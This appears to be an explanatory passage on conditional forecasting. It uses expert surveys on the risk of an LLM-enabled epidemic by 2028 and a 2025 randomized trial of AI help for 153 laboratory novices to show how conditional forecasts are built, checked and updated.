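Forecasters can also ask experts what they would believe if a measurable event happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey about large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots. In the survey, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would deliberately or accidentally cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

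The median expert put the chance at 0.3%. The institute then asked what the chance would be if AI reached certain results by early 2026. If AI matched the best team of human specialists on a test of solving laboratory problems, the median rose to 1.5%.

An invented expert shows how the two numbers fit together. This expert thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will match the specialists in time. The risk is 1.5% if it does and 0.17% if it doesn't:

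0.10 × 1.5% + 0.90 × 0.17% = 0.3%

If AI then reaches the score, the expert should raise the estimate from 0.3% to 1.5%. The analyst no longer needs an opinion about when AI will reach the score, because the test result shows that it has.

Most participants expected AI to match the specialists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. They were wrong by at least five years, but the conditional forecast still included an estimate for this situation, which a single overall percentage would not have done.

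It is less clear that the answer was right. Later in 2025 the institute asked 77 other people about nearly the same risk, also for 2028. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report that their median was again 0.3%, although AI had reached the test score months before. Perhaps many of them did not know about the result. Or perhaps they knew, but thought AI had passed much earlier than expected because the test was easier, and so less meaningful, than it had seemed, not because AI was more capable than they had thought.

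The earlier survey, of 46 experts and 22 generalists, suggests that conditional forecasts are also useful for comparing policies. In a scenario where AI gave many non-experts dangerous skills, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% a year, or 0.4% if AI companies and suppliers of laboratory materials adopted certain safeguards. Nobody can check these figures against outcomes, because even the higher risk would probably produce no event for decades.

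### Predicting the trial with 153 novices

A trial with people can show whether a high test score leads to practical ability. From June to August 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Participants had eight weeks, and the main measure was how many completed all three core tasks.

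Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters to predict the results before they were available. The forecasters were 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table gives some of the median predictions for the share of people who would complete the three tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
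| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The median forecast implied that 21 of the 77 people in the group with AI would succeed, about five times the four who did. The forecasters also overestimated the success rate of the group without AI, by a factor of nearly two. In METR's trial, by contrast, developers estimated the baseline fairly well but got AI's effect wrong.

The trial's results are much less clear on how much AI helped. Only nine people across the two groups completed all three tasks, so the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes every forecast ratio in the table. The forecasters expected people with AI to do better, but the trial was too small to show whether they were right.

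After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled data from the individual tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task. The virologists' forecasts implied a ratio of 1.3, close to the pooled estimate, even though their predicted success rates were the furthest off. Superforecasters best judged how difficult the work was, but virologists may have been better at judging AI's effect. There were only 17 virologists, and the trial result was too uncertain to be sure.

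Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with AI became less convinced that it had helped them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have. An interviewer who asked only the group without AI would have heard growing optimism.

Parry and colleagues also used the trial as a simple version of Cooke's test. They scored the forecasters on 12 questions that the trial had answered, then looked separately at the top-scoring fifth, which consisted of ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. This group's original median for the risk of an outbreak in 2028 was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all forecasters. The middle half of the group's answers still ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, about a 70-fold range. The test questions were about how novices perform in a laboratory, and forecasters who predict that equally well can still disagree about how often an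 outbreak would follow.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Parry and colleagues also asked for risks conditional on the results of a repeat of the trial in 2026. The median risk was 0.7% if 25% of people with AI and only 5% of those without it succeeded, and 1.3% if half of those with AI succeeded. These figures don't fit well with the original answers. Before the results, the median forecaster expected 27% of people with AI to succeed using 2025 models. That should have meant a risk of around 0.7%, but the median risk at that point was 0.3%. The medians may come from different people, so individual forecasters may have been consistent, but an analyst who asks for conditional forecasts should check that each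 person's numbers agree.

After seeing the trial's results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of people with AI would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Half of the 2026 predictions were between 6% and 7.5%, a range equal to about one person in a group of 77. Their earlier forecast was five times too high, and their new forecast for 2026 was just above the latest result, which came from four successes with models from mid-2025.
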